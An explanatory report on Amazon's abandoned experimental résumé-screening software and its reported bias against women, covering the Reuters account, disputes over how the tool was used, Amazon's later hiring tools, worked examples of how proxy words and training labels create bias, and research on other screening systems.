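# Amazon's abandoned résumé-screening AI and its bias against women

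## What Reuters reported and how Amazon responded

From 2014 until about the start of 2017, Amazon developed experimental software that scored job candidates from the text of their résumés. By 2015 the company had realized that the software treated women unfairly when it rated candidates for software development and other technical jobs. Engineers edited it, executives lost hope for it, and Amazon disbanded the team. Outsiders first learned of the project on October 10, 2018, when Reuters published Jeffrey Dastin's article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The article reported what five people familiar with the work had told Dastin on condition of anonymity. Amazon has not published a technical account of the project.

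A résumé-screening model is software that scores or ranks applicants from the text of their résumés. It gets its scoring rule from training data, which consists of past examples such as old résumés. Each example normally comes with a label, the outcome that the builders want the model to predict, such as whether the company hired the person or how well the person performed in the job. A term weight is how much a word raises or lowers a résumé's score. A proxy is a feature other than sex that carries information about a person's sex, such as a degree from a women's college, because nearly everyone who holds one is a woman.

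### The project, 2014 to 2017

Amazon set up the team at its engineering hub in Edinburgh, where it grew to around a dozen people. The company was about to hire on a large scale, and its global workforce more than tripled to 575,700 between June 2015 and the publication of the Reuters article. One of Dastin's sources called the project a "holy grail" that everyone wanted, a machine that would take in 100 résumés and return the top five, whom Amazon would then hire. The software gave candidates between one and five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon.

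The sources described two jobs for the software, though most short accounts of the case mention only one. The first was to review applicants' résumés. The second, which the sources gave as the Edinburgh group's goal, was to crawl the web for people worth recruiting, whether or not they had applied. An error in reviewing a résumé denies the applicant a fair reading. If the web search wrongly passes over someone, no recruiter contacts them, and they have no way of knowing they were missed.

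The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each one to recognize about 50,000 terms that appeared on past candidates' résumés. The training data consisted of résumés submitted to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. Dastin gave no percentage, and outsiders could not easily estimate one because Amazon did not disclose how many women it employed in technical roles. For the same reason, a chart beside Dastin's article showed the share of men and women among technical staff at Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft but not at Amazon.

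The fault that made the case famous was that the software lowered the score of a résumé containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also marked down graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. It gave little weight to skills that were common among applicants for computing jobs, such as the ability to write particular programming languages. It gave more weight to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' résumés, and candidates who described themselves with them got higher scores. These words and college names are all proxies for sex, but they differ greatly in strength. The name of a women's college makes it nearly certain that the applicant is a woman, while "executed" makes it only slightly more likely that the applicant is a man. A model can learn such weights from its training data without any engineer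 having written a rule about women.

Some of these details are better sourced than others. Several people familiar with the matter supported the account of the colleges, but only one described the favored verbs. Dastin gives no source for the explanation that the models became biased by learning from résumés sent in mostly by men. The explanation is plausible, but a reader cannot tell whether Amazon's engineers had established it by testing the models or whether it just seemed natural to everyone involved.

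Besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified candidates for all kinds of jobs because of problems with the underlying data. The sources described the results as close to random. Such a model can still penalize women consistently, because its score can drop whenever a particular word appears even if it barely distinguishes good engineers from poor ones.

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms it had found. The sources doubted that this was enough, since the models might find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. Dastin's article does not report that the edited models went on to disadvantage women, or that anyone tested them and found them fair. It also gives no date for the edits, so it is largely unclear what happened between the discovery in 2015 and the end of the project.

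Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, more than a year and a half before the public heard of it. The sources said executives had "lost hope" for the project, and they linked the shutdown to the near-random results. Press coverage soon gave the bias as the whole reason. On the day of the Reuters story, Meyer (2018) wrote in *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, in the business magazine *Fortune*, that the team had decided it was impossible to keep the system from finding new ways to discriminate. The Reuters sources had said only that there was no guarantee it wouldn't. Going by the Reuters account, Amazon might well have dropped the software even if it had treated men and women alike, because it did not find good candidates.

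### The dispute over use

The sources told Dastin that Amazon's recruiters looked at the software's recommendations when they searched for new hires, but never relied solely on its rankings. Amazon declined to discuss the technology's problems and said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". According to Dastin, the company did not elaborate, and it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

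Amazon issued that denial after the story had begun to run. Newspapers that took the story from the wire on October 10 printed an earlier text, in which Amazon declined to comment on the recruiting engine or its challenges and said only that it was committed to workplace diversity and equality. That text survives in Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) and, shortened, in Oman Observer's *Amazon scraps gender-biased secret AI recruiting tool* (2018). Meyer's article ends with a note that *Fortune* had updated it to include Amazon's statement, and a spokesperson gave the same sentence to the careers site Ladders after the Reuters report. A 2019 copy of Dastin's article has the denial in place of the line about diversity.

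The passage about recruiters looking at the recommendations is the same in the early and late versions of the Reuters article. Reuters therefore kept its sources' account after receiving Amazon's denial, and added only the sentence on what Amazon did not dispute.

If recruiters used the rankings to decide whom to approach, they were using the software to search, and Amazon could say with some literal accuracy that nobody had used it to "evaluate" a candidate. The sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations "when searching for new hires", which fits this reading, as does the web-crawling task they described. But Amazon has never explained what it meant, so this reading is a guess. Even if it is correct, a woman whom the software ranked low could still have missed a call from a recruiter.

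The British trade magazine Recruiter gave a third account. Its article *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* added to the Reuters material that, as the magazine understood it, the project never left a trial or development phase and Amazon never rolled it out to a larger group. The magazine also understood that Amazon had abandoned the project for many reasons, among them that it never returned strong candidates. It gave no source for this. The account agrees with the Reuters sources on the quality of the candidates. It is also compatible with what they said about the tool's use, because a trial may run on real vacancies, and a tool that never reached "a larger group" may still have reached a small one. If correct, the account does rule out a finished system that decided who got jobs across Amazon.

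### Gaps in the public record

The largest technical gap in the public account is that nobody has stated what standard Amazon's models used to judge candidates. Dastin reported that the models learned from patterns in résumés that people had submitted, but résumés alone do not show which candidates were good, so the team must have supplied some standard of success. It could have been whom Amazon hired, whom it interviewed or who later did well, or the software may simply have scored new résumés by their similarity to old ones. Each of these choices would produce bias in a different way and require a different fix.

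The type of model is also unknown, and the Reuters account is consistent with either a simple or a more complicated one. In a simple model, an engineer could find a negative weight for the word "women's" in the scoring rule. In a more complicated one, the engineer would have to change the word on a test résumé and see how the score changed.

There is good evidence that the faults existed, since Reuters had five sources with knowledge of the project and Amazon disputed none of the specific faults, but the harm can't be measured from what was reported. Neither Amazon nor the sources gave average scores for men and women, so the size of the gap between them is unknown. The word "women's" may have lowered a candidate's rating by a small fraction of a star or by several stars. There are also no error rates, which would show how often the software passed over qualified women compared with equally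 qualified men. It is unclear whether the reported faults affected all 500 models or only some of those for technical jobs. Nobody has said how many candidates the software scored, how many of them were women, or whether any woman lost a chance of a job because of it.

### Amazon's later hiring tools

Amazon continued to pursue automated hiring after it closed the project. One of Dastin's sources said that the company had kept a "much-watered down version" of the engine for rudimentary chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity. Amazon's *Machine Learning Scientist*, an undated advertisement for a job in Edinburgh, is consistent with that account. In it, the company sought someone to build "fair systems which automate recruitment processes" and to help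 it recruit diverse teams.

The next substantial disclosure also came from a leak, when Recode, Vox's technology site, obtained an internal Amazon paper from 2021 about a tool named Automated Applicant Evaluation. According to the recruiting trade site ERE, which quoted Recode's report, the tool was meant to predict which applicants for certain corporate and warehouse jobs would succeed, and to send them straight to an interview without involving a recruiter. It selected applications that resembled the résumés of Amazon's high-performing employees. Unlike the first tool, this one has a rough public description of its label, which was success in the job as Amazon judged it. ERE pointed out that if the earlier human hiring was biased, the tool's selections would be too.

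In the paper's brief passage on fairness, Amazon's staff wrote that the model had reached a precision "comparable to that of the manual process" and was "not evidencing adverse impact". Precision here would ordinarily mean the share of the model's picks who turn out to be suitable. Adverse impact, in US employment practice, means a selection rate that is substantially lower for one group than for another. The quoted passage contains no selection rates and does not name the groups that Amazon compared. The claim is still more specific than any the company made about the first system, and Amazon's staff wrote it for colleagues rather than for the press.

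ERE treated the abandoned software as an earlier version of this tool. How much the two have in common is uncertain, but both have a link to Edinburgh. Amazon's *Machine Learning Engineer II, Intelligent Talent Acquisition* (2025), an advertisement for a job there, described a group called Lead Generation and Detection Services, whose portfolio included matching people to jobs, "person screening", duplicate profile detection and "automated applicant evaluation". Duplicate profile detection corresponds to the chore that the Reuters source had mentioned in 2018, and "automated applicant evaluation" to the tool in the leaked paper. Another advertisement for the group, Amazon's *Software Development Manager, Lead Generation and Detection Services (LEGENDS)*, gave "fairly matching millions of applicants" to suitable roles as an example of the work. None of this shows that any code or data from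 the 2014 project survives in the present systems.

Amazon has since acknowledged on its corporate website that, for certain types of roles, it uses machine learning to identify candidates who can move forward without waiting for a recruiter to review their résumés. The recruiting team reviews everyone else's. By this description, the software can advance applicants but cannot reject them, which limits the harm a bad score can do. Some harm would remain if the software fast-tracked men more often than women, because more women would then have to wait for a recruiter.

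Amazon says it studies each new tool before launch to check that it benefits different groups similarly, and afterward monitors whether outcomes are comparable "across gender and race identities". It also says that successful candidates tend to be more diverse when the company uses the tool. It gives no figures for these claims and does not explain how close two groups' outcomes must be to count as comparable.

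In a later account, Amazon reports encouraging early results from technology that judges how well candidates fit a role. The only figure it gives is that candidates assessed with the technology who reach an interview are 24% more likely to get a positive outcome from their first round than candidates evaluated without it. The figure excludes those who did not reach an interview, and Amazon does not break it down by sex. The company also says that all its AI hiring tools undergo "regular and rigorous testing" for fairness, security and effectiveness, but again gives no results.

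On April 28, 2026, Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began offering other employers a preview of hiring software called Connect Talent. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent for AI-powered hiring (now available in Preview)* (2026) describes AI agents that hold structured voice interviews with candidates at any hour, administer skills assessments and score the results for a recruiter to review. CGTN (2026) reported that an AWS executive said candidates would know that AI was screening them. According to TechTarget's *Amazon Connect Talent*, another executive, Pasquale DeMaio, told the trade press that AWS had based the product on Amazon's own AI hiring systems and that the AI was "less judgmental" than humans.

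The product scores candidates' answers to questions that AI agents write from a job description, whereas the 2014 software scored the vocabulary of résumés. Amazon says that it hides candidates' names and identifying information from recruiters, who see competency scores and performance data instead of résumés and make the final decision. AWS's *Amazon Connect Talent FAQs* says that the product applies the same criteria to every candidate and provides a complete audit trail. Consistency alone is a weak safeguard, because a model that deducts points for the word "women's" on every résumé is also consistent. The FAQ includes no bias-test results, by sex or by any other characteristic.

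AWS's contract terms make customers responsible for much of the work of finding bias. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded the version of May 28, 2026. Under that version, Connect Talent is not intended to be the sole basis for employment decisions, and employers must review its output before relying on it. They must also monitor the output for signs of discrimination, correct any they find, and keep records of any bias audits the law requires. AWS's own efforts to reduce bias do not relieve them of these duties. The condition about not using Connect Talent as the sole basis for decisions closely resembles what the Reuters sources said in 2018, that Amazon's recruiters looked at the rankings but did not rely on them alone.

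Two days after the launch, the blog jmason.ie (2026) carried a critic's complaint that AWS had announced the product without the guidance customers would need to comply with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The contract terms mention audits but leave customers to work out what the law requires. The critic also objected that hiding names from recruiters does not solve the problem, because speech patterns, zip codes and education history can stand in for a protected characteristic. Amazon's first system illustrates this point, since its reported faults involved a word, a few verbs and two colleges rather than names.

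## How a résumé model can learn to penalize women

A model trained on past hiring decisions learns to mark down a word when applicants who used it were hired less often than other applicants. A shortage of women among the applicants does not by itself create that difference in hiring rates. The usual explanation of Amazon's problem, that the software learned to favor men because most of the résumés came from men, is therefore incomplete. Whether the shortage is enough to cause bias depends largely on the model's label, meaning the outcome it was trained to predict, which Amazon has never disclosed.

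### Numbers, hiring rates and resemblance

The figures in this example are invented. Over several years, 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company for engineering jobs. The word "women's" appears on 200 of the women's résumés and on none of the men's. A simple model learns from the company's hiring decisions and gives each word a weight, which is the logarithm of an odds ratio. The odds are the number of applicants hired divided by the number rejected, and the ratio is the odds for résumés that contain the word divided by the odds for résumés that don't. A weight of zero means the word doesn't affect the score, and a negative weight lowers it.

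Suppose the company hires 10% of the men and 10% of the women. Of the 200 applicants with "women's" on their résumés, 20 are hired, and of the other 9,800, 980 are hired. The odds of being hired are one to nine in both groups, so the model gives the word a weight of 0 and doesn't penalize it, even though nine-tenths of both the applicants and the hires are men.

Now suppose the company hires 10% of the men and 5% of the women. Only 10 of the 200 applicants with the word are hired, against 940 of the 9,800 without it. The odds are 10/190 and 940/8,860, so their ratio is slightly less than one half and the weight is about −0.70. Women who don't use the word also have a 5% chance of being hired, so the clubs and teams it refers to don't cause the negative weight. The word serves as a proxy for sex, and its weight would be zero if the model had each applicant's sex as a separate input.

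Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the same distinction on real data, though not on résumés. In one experiment, they trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then measured how much more often it recognized high-earning men than high-earning women. The gap was 8 percentage points with all the training data, 9 after they removed 80% of the women, and 21 after they removed every woman. Relabeling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners also produced a gap of 21 points, and relabeling all of them produced a gap of 55. In most of their other datasets, too, removing members of the disadvantaged group made little difference.

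Having fewer women than men in the training data does no harm by itself, with two exceptions. The first is when the same words predict success differently for men and women. Suppose "coordinated" is equally common on men's and women's résumés, but 15% of the women who use it succeed and only 5% of the men. In a pool that is 90% male, the overall success rate for the word is 6%, and a model that ignores sex applies that figure to everyone. In an evenly divided pool the figure would be 10%, which is still too low for the women but much closer. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. Under its assumptions, the model misses more of the smaller group's qualified members than of the larger group's, and the gap grows at least in proportion to how far the larger group's share exceeds one half.

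The other exception is luck. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned more than 500,000 bank account applications to groups, then trained models to detect fraud. The models treated the groups alike on average, even when one group made up 99% of the data. But with such unequal groups, the results varied widely between random assignments, and some models were unfair to one group or the other. In the invented company with equal hiring rates, 200 résumés containing "women's" should yield about 20 hires, but 12 or 28 would not be surprising, and would give the word a weight of about −0.55 or +0.38. The name of a small college would appear on far fewer résumés, so luck could move its weight further.

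All of this assumes the model compares hired applicants with rejected ones. Amazon's software may instead have rewarded résumés for resembling those of past hires. In the company that hires 10% of each sex, 20 of the 1,000 hires, or 2%, have "women's" on their résumés. A model that scores words by how common they are among hires will give this one a very low score, even though the women who used it were hired at the same rate as everyone else. It will give the same score to any other word that 2% of hires use, such as the name of an obscure programming language.

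In a resemblance model, a shortage of women among past hires lowers women's scores. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women use the verb "executed", and the reverse is true of "supported". If the company hired 900 men and 100 women, 28% of those hired use "executed" and 12% use "supported", so the model scores "executed" higher. If it had hired 500 men and 500 women, each verb would appear on 20% of their résumés and score the same. The usual explanation is therefore right about a resemblance model but incomplete for a model trained on who got hired.

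Accounts of the Amazon case differ on whether the tool learned only from the résumés of successful people or also from those of rejected applicants. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman (2018) took the training data to be the résumés of Amazon's own engineers, and argued that software told to find similar résumés is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. *The Resume Paradox* (2023), a study of how men's and women's résumés differ in language, also describes the tool as a search for applicants who looked like successful employees. Dastin, however, described the training data as résumés submitted to the company, which would ordinarily include those of many people it turned down. The Spoke's *Is AI Sexist?*, an essay by a computer science professor at Wellesley College, says the software learned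 from both successful and rejected applicants. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) says the model learned from hiring data that men were more likely to get jobs.

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, attribute the bias to unequal hiring rates and point out that Amazon had mostly hired men for technical roles. That is not enough to establish unequal rates, because the invented company also hires nine men for every woman, and its rates are equal. To know whether Amazon's rates differed, one would need to know how many men and women applied and how many of each Amazon hired, and the Reuters article gives neither.

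### Why deleting words fails

Amazon's edits may not have helped much, because a model can still favor men through other words. Suppose the company that hires 10% of men and 5% of women deletes "women's" from every résumé. "Executed" again appears on 30% of men's résumés and 10% of women's, but it is unrelated to skill, so within each sex the company hires people who use it at the same rate as people who don't. The verb appears on the résumés of 2,700 men and 100 women, and the company hires 270 of those men and 5 of those women, or 9.8% of the group. Of the 7,200 applicants who don't use it, the company hires 675, or 9.4%. The model gives "executed" a weight of about +0.05 only because the people who use it are more often men.

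One such word has little effect, but many can add up. If 70 verbs followed this pattern, an average man's résumé would contain 21 of them and an average woman's 7. In a model that simply adds up the weights, the 14 extra verbs would put the man ahead by about 0.7, as much as the penalty that the company had just deleted. This disadvantage would affect women in general, not only the 200 with "women's" on their résumés.

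More sophisticated models fit all the weights together, which avoids counting the same information repeatedly, but they have the same problem. The more accurately the words jointly identify an applicant's sex, the closer the gap comes to 0.75, the full difference between men's and women's log odds of getting hired. Each of Amazon's models had about 50,000 terms, so many other words could still indicate an applicant's sex after the edits.

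Adding more women to the training data would not fix the problem either if the hiring rates stayed unequal. In the table, women use each word at the same rate throughout, and only the hiring rates and the number of women change.

| Invented applicant pool | Weight of "women's" | Weight of "executed" |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 men and 1,000 women; 10% of each hired | 0 | 0 |
| 9,000 men and 1,000 women; 10% and 5% hired | −0.70 | +0.05 |
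| 5,000 men and 5,000 women; 10% and 5% hired | −0.47 | +0.21 |

With equal numbers of men and women, the penalty on "women's" shrinks, but the reward for "executed" becomes four times as large. The absence of "executed" is a better clue to a person's sex in this pool than in the mostly male one, where it revealed little because most people who didn't use the verb were also men.

Removing proxies can work if engineers remove enough of them. Ceccon and colleagues left sex out of the inputs to their census model, but a classifier given the remaining information about a random man and a random woman could still tell which was which about 93% of the time. The researchers then repeatedly deleted the feature most closely correlated with sex and retrained the model, until the classifier could only guess. Biased labels did less harm as the proxies became weaker. In his article, Dastin does not say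 whether Amazon's team tried to predict applicants' sex from the words left after its edits.

### The choice of label

Prejudiced managers can distort the training data differently depending on whether the label is who got hired or how well the people hired later performed. Rambachan and Roth (2019) showed in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that, under certain conditions, the more biased the managers are against a group, the more favorably a model trained on later performance rates that group. They called this bias reversal.

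In another invented example, a group of men and women have identical résumés. In interviews, managers can tell that half of the men and half of the women have an 80% chance of doing the job well, while the rest have a 60% chance. The company's data do not record this impression. Unbiased managers hire everyone in the group. Biased managers hire all the men, but only the women who have an 80% chance. The table gives the score that a model would assign to this résumé under three labels.

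| Label | Training data | Men | Women, unbiased managers | Women, biased managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performed well | Hired applicants only | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Was hired | All applicants | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Was hired and performed well | All applicants | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Biased managers hold women to a higher standard, so the women they hire are better on average than their résumés suggest. A model trained only on these hires links their success to the traits recorded in its data, so it overrates other women with similar résumés. A model trained to predict the hiring decision, or one that counts every rejected applicant as a failure, copies the managers' bias.

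In Rambachan and Roth's model, a manager hires a man if his expected performance is at least c, and a woman if hers is at least c + τ, where τ measures the manager's bias. (Their example concerns Black applicants, but the mathematics is the same.) Let m be the average performance of all women with a given résumé, and let u be the amount by which the manager's private information raises or lowers the estimate for a particular woman. The manager hires her if u is at least c + τ − m. The screening model's prediction for that résumé is m plus the average u among the women hired. Raising τ removes the women with the lowest values of u, so the average among those who remain cannot fall.

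The result compares a model trained on biased managers' hires with one trained on fair managers' hires, and it does not mean that the first model is fair. It assumes that managers have useful information that the data lack, that their bias takes the form of a higher bar, and that the company measures performance without bias. The last assumption is doubtful in practice, since *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites research in which managers underestimated women's potential. The result also assumes that the model can tell which group an applicant belongs to. It still holds if words on the résumé reveal sex completely, but if they reveal it only partly, more bias among managers may either raise or lower women's scores.

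Li and colleagues studied applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Their model predicted whether an applicant, once interviewed, would receive an offer and accept it, rather than imitating recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. It selected a larger share of women than the recruiters had. But it reduced the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected from 9.4% to 4.2%, so training a model on a later hiring outcome does not protect every group. A second version, which gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were more uncertain, raised that share to 24.3%.

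If Amazon trained its models on performance, bias reversal would not lead us to expect the reported penalties. They could still have arisen if the performance ratings were biased against women, or if the software looked for résumés that resembled those of good performers. Amazon's later Automated Applicant Evaluation did look for such a resemblance, and a tool that does so can mark down words that are rare in good performers' résumés even when the ratings are fair.

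### Biased decisions and real differences

Even if Amazon did hire women at a lower rate than men, the cause would be unclear. Weerts and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. Managers may have turned down women who would have done the job well, making past hiring decisions a biased measure of ability. Or the decisions may have reflected a real difference among applicants, because women had been discouraged from technical careers and fewer of those who applied were suitable.

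The company that hires 10% of men and 5% of women may or may not be biased. Perhaps 10% of the women were suitable and managers rejected half of them, or perhaps only 5% were suitable and managers judged everyone correctly. The hiring records are identical, so the model gives "women's" a weight of −0.70 in both cases. Checking the model against more of the company's old decisions would not show which case is true, because any bias would be in those decisions too. Ceccon and colleagues warn that biased labels can escape detection in this way, and that it may be impossible to distinguish them from real group differences using the data alone.

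If the hiring decisions were biased, the company needs a better label, but if the difference was real, it needs better evidence of skill. A word like "women's" is a crude substitute for that evidence because it penalizes suitable and unsuitable women alike. If a model measured the relevant skills well enough, the word would not improve its predictions. Amazon's models reportedly gave little weight to common programming skills, which may be because a skill that nearly everyone lists can't separate hires from rejections.

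### Women's clubs and colleges

One objection to the usual account is that Amazon's software penalized résumés that listed women's clubs or either of two women's colleges, which is different from penalizing women. Most women never attend a women's college. The model might also have marked down the colleges because they were small or because few of their graduates applied for engineering jobs, rather than because their students were women.

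If the invented company hired 10% of men and 10% of women overall, but only 5% of the women with "women's" on their résumés, the word would get a weight of about −0.76. That is a slightly larger penalty than the −0.70 it gets when the company hires all women at half the men's rate. A penalty on the word therefore does not prove that the model disadvantaged women as a whole.

Wellesley's figures also suggest that the model may have learned how to weigh a college from very few graduates. According to The Spoke, Wellesley's computer science department had only 6 graduates in 2008, though it had 55 in 2018. Wellesley students are also especially likely to have "women's" in their application materials, according to the essay, because they take courses with titles such as "Introduction to Women's and Gender Studies". If Amazon's two colleges were like Wellesley, the penalties for the word and for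 the colleges may have been partly the same fault.

The objection is harder to reconcile with the reported preference for "executed" and "captured", which would lower the scores even of women who had never joined a women's club or attended a women's college. But only one of Dastin's sources described this preference, and nobody has said how much the verbs affected scores. It is unclear whether the software put most women at a disadvantage or mainly a minority of them. A direct test would compare the average scores of equally qualified men and women, with and without the penalized terms, but those scores are not available.

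### Which mechanisms fit the Reuters account

A model trained on hiring decisions that favored men would have every fault the sources described. It would penalize the word "women's" and the two colleges, reward verbs that men use more often, and give little weight to skills that hired and rejected applicants had in common. A model trained on biased performance ratings could have the same faults.

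Another possibility, that the model scored résumés by how closely they resembled those of past hires, fits the evidence nearly as well. The simplest version of this would have given a high score to a programming language that most hires listed, but the model gave common skills little weight. However, many text-matching systems deliberately discount words that appear in most documents, and Amazon's may have done so.

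If the model was trained to predict who was hired, and the company hired men and women at equal rates, having more résumés from men would not be enough to make the model penalize women. That would also require chance, or words that predicted success differently for men and women. Chance could plausibly explain the result for the two colleges, and it would be consistent with models whose results were close to random. It explains less well why several faults all favored men, although people looking for bias against women would have been more likely to notice and remember those faults.

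Anyone with access to the models could have distinguished between some of these explanations by checking how they scored the word "men's", as in "men's rowing team". In the invented company that hires women at half the men's rate, the word would get a slightly positive weight, about +0.06 if it appeared on 200 men's résumés. A simple resemblance model would penalize it as heavily as "women's", provided it was equally rare among the hires. The sources did not mention how the software treated it.

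## What studies of other hiring systems show

Outsiders cannot test Amazon's models, but researchers have tested other software that screens job applicants. Their results support the claim, common in accounts of the Amazon case, that résumés reveal an applicant's sex in so many ways that deleting a few words does little. They give less support to the idea that software trained on an employer's past hiring will usually mark women down. In several studies, such software slightly favored women or selected more of them than recruiters had.

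### How much résumés reveal about sex

In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc studied 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US information-technology firms. They measured how much text they had to delete before a model could no longer tell men's résumés from women's. Differences in training and experience could have revealed applicants' sex, so they paired 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had the same degree level and field of study, and similar experience and skills.

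The table shows how often a model correctly identified which résumé was the man's and which was the woman's when given one chosen at random from each group. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The simple model counts words, while BigBird is a language model that also uses their context.

| Text removed from the résumés | Model | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Simple | 85% |
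| Names, email addresses and web links | Simple | 78% |
| Also 29 gendered words, such as "women's" and "waitress" | Simple | 75% |
| Also hobbies | Simple | 75% |
| The same | BigBird | 82% |
| Also the 1,000 words most predictive of sex | BigBird | 78% |
| Also the top 10,000 | BigBird | 72% |
| Also the top 20,000 | BigBird | 64% |
| Also the top 40,000 | BigBird | 54% |

Deleting the gendered words, the step closest to what Amazon's engineers reportedly did, lowered the figure by only three points. Switching to the more capable model then raised it by seven points.

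After names, gendered words and hobbies were removed, the words most predictive of women included "hopper" and "grace", probably from the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing. "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, was also near the top. Such names were reportedly a strong clue in Amazon's résumés too. "Executed" and "captured" were not among the 20 verbs most predictive of men.

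The researchers also trained a screening model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. Its accuracy held steady until they had deleted more than 10,000 words, which brought the sex predictor down to about 70%. Deleting more words made the screening model less accurate, and it was useless by the time the résumés revealed almost nothing about sex. An employer could therefore hide much of the information about sex, but not all of it, without losing accuracy.

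These figures may overstate how well the deletions worked. The researchers did not retrain BigBird after each round, and a retrained model might have found other clues. The study shows that a model trained on biased decisions would have plenty of ways to copy the bias, but the researchers did not report whether their own screening model favored men.

### A keyword model that did better than recruiters

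Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied software that resembled Amazon's in several ways. A large multinational company had built it to screen applicants for software engineering jobs, using several hundred thousand past applications. The software counted words on résumés, including verbs such as "served" and "directed", and did not use names or demographic data. The label for each past application was whether the company had offered the applicant a job. Applicants whom recruiters had rejected without an interview counted as failures, so the label could have passed on the recruiters' bias.

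The company tested the software on about 40,000 new applicants. The software estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, got an interview automatically, while recruiters screened the rest as usual. The interviewers did not know how a candidate had been selected.

Candidates whom the software picked but recruiters would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates whom both picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, measured by the amount of code they added and deleted. Cowgill says that the software increased the hiring of women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges. But the draft's section on differences between groups is blank, so the size of the gain for women is unknown.

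Cowgill attributes the result to recruiters being biased but inconsistent. Suppose they repeatedly choose between a woman with probability p₁ of passing the interview and a man with probability p₀, and pick the woman a fraction q of the time. Candidates without an interview count as failures, so the model estimates the woman's chance of success as q × p₁ and the man's as (1 − q) × p₀.

If p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 30%, the woman is the better choice. When recruiters pick her 40% of the time, the model's estimates are 24% for her and 18% for him, so it always picks her and does better than the recruiters. When they pick her only 25% of the time, the estimates are 15% for her and 22.5% for him, so the model always picks him and does worse than they did.

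Recruiters' inconsistent decisions can show that the candidates they disfavor are much better than the ones they prefer, but training a model on them does not remove a bias against equally good candidates. This limit matters for the Amazon case. If the woman and the man are equally likely to pass, the model will rate her higher only if recruiters already pick her more than half the time. If they usually pick the man, the model will always rate him higher.

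Several differences could explain why this software chose good candidates and Amazon's reportedly did not, though nobody has tested any of them. The company Cowgill studied trained one model on hundreds of thousands of applications for one kind of job, while Amazon's 500 models may each have had far less data. Cowgill's software was trained to predict a clearly defined outcome. It is not known what outcome Amazon's was trained to predict, and the Reuters sources blamed problems with the data for its poor results. The company Cowgill studied also used its software only to give extra interviews to the top 2% of applicants, and the interviewers could reject bad picks.

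Cowgill also points out that a negative weight does not show who loses when software replaces recruiters. Suppose a certain word on a résumé halves an applicant's chances with recruiters but cuts them by only a quarter with the software. The word has a negative weight, yet applicants who use it are better off with the software. Amazon's software reportedly penalized the word "women's", but without comparable figures for Amazon's recruiters, nobody can say whether women did worse under the software than under the recruiters.

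Like Cowgill's software, Li and colleagues' model selected more women than recruiters had. In a field experiment by Avery and coauthors, unaided evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when evaluators saw applicants' AI scores. The researchers concluded that an AI tool would have to be substantially biased against women to produce less gender diversity than hiring without AI.

A score can also spread a bias, because people who see it tend to defer to it. In Cowgill's test, recruiters agreed with 60% of the software's picks when they judged the candidates independently, and with 85% when they knew what the software had chosen. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés alongside simulated AI with racial preferences. Norton (2026) covers University of Washington research in a trade-press article titled *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased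 Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Amazon's rankings could therefore have influenced its recruiters considerably, even if the recruiters never relied on the rankings alone.

### Language models that score résumés

A large language model learns from a large amount of general text, and an employer can ask it to score a résumé without training it on the company's own hiring records. A model used this way cannot directly copy the company's past decisions, although it may have picked up biases elsewhere.

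*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favored women, the opposite of the bias in Amazon's system. The researchers generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, randomly combining real-world work experience, education and skills, and gave each a name that suggested the applicant's sex and race. They asked GPT-3.5 to score the résumés from 0 to 100. Women scored about 0.45 points higher than otherwise similar men, including in occupations with relatively few women.

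Such a small difference matters mainly near a cutoff. If the employer accepted scores of 80 or more, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with similar white men, white women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to pass, Black women 1.7 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

The researchers later extended the experiment to five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. According to their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. The researchers did not test the causes, but they suggest that the models' training text may overrepresent certain social views, or that developers may have overcorrected when they tried to remove bias.

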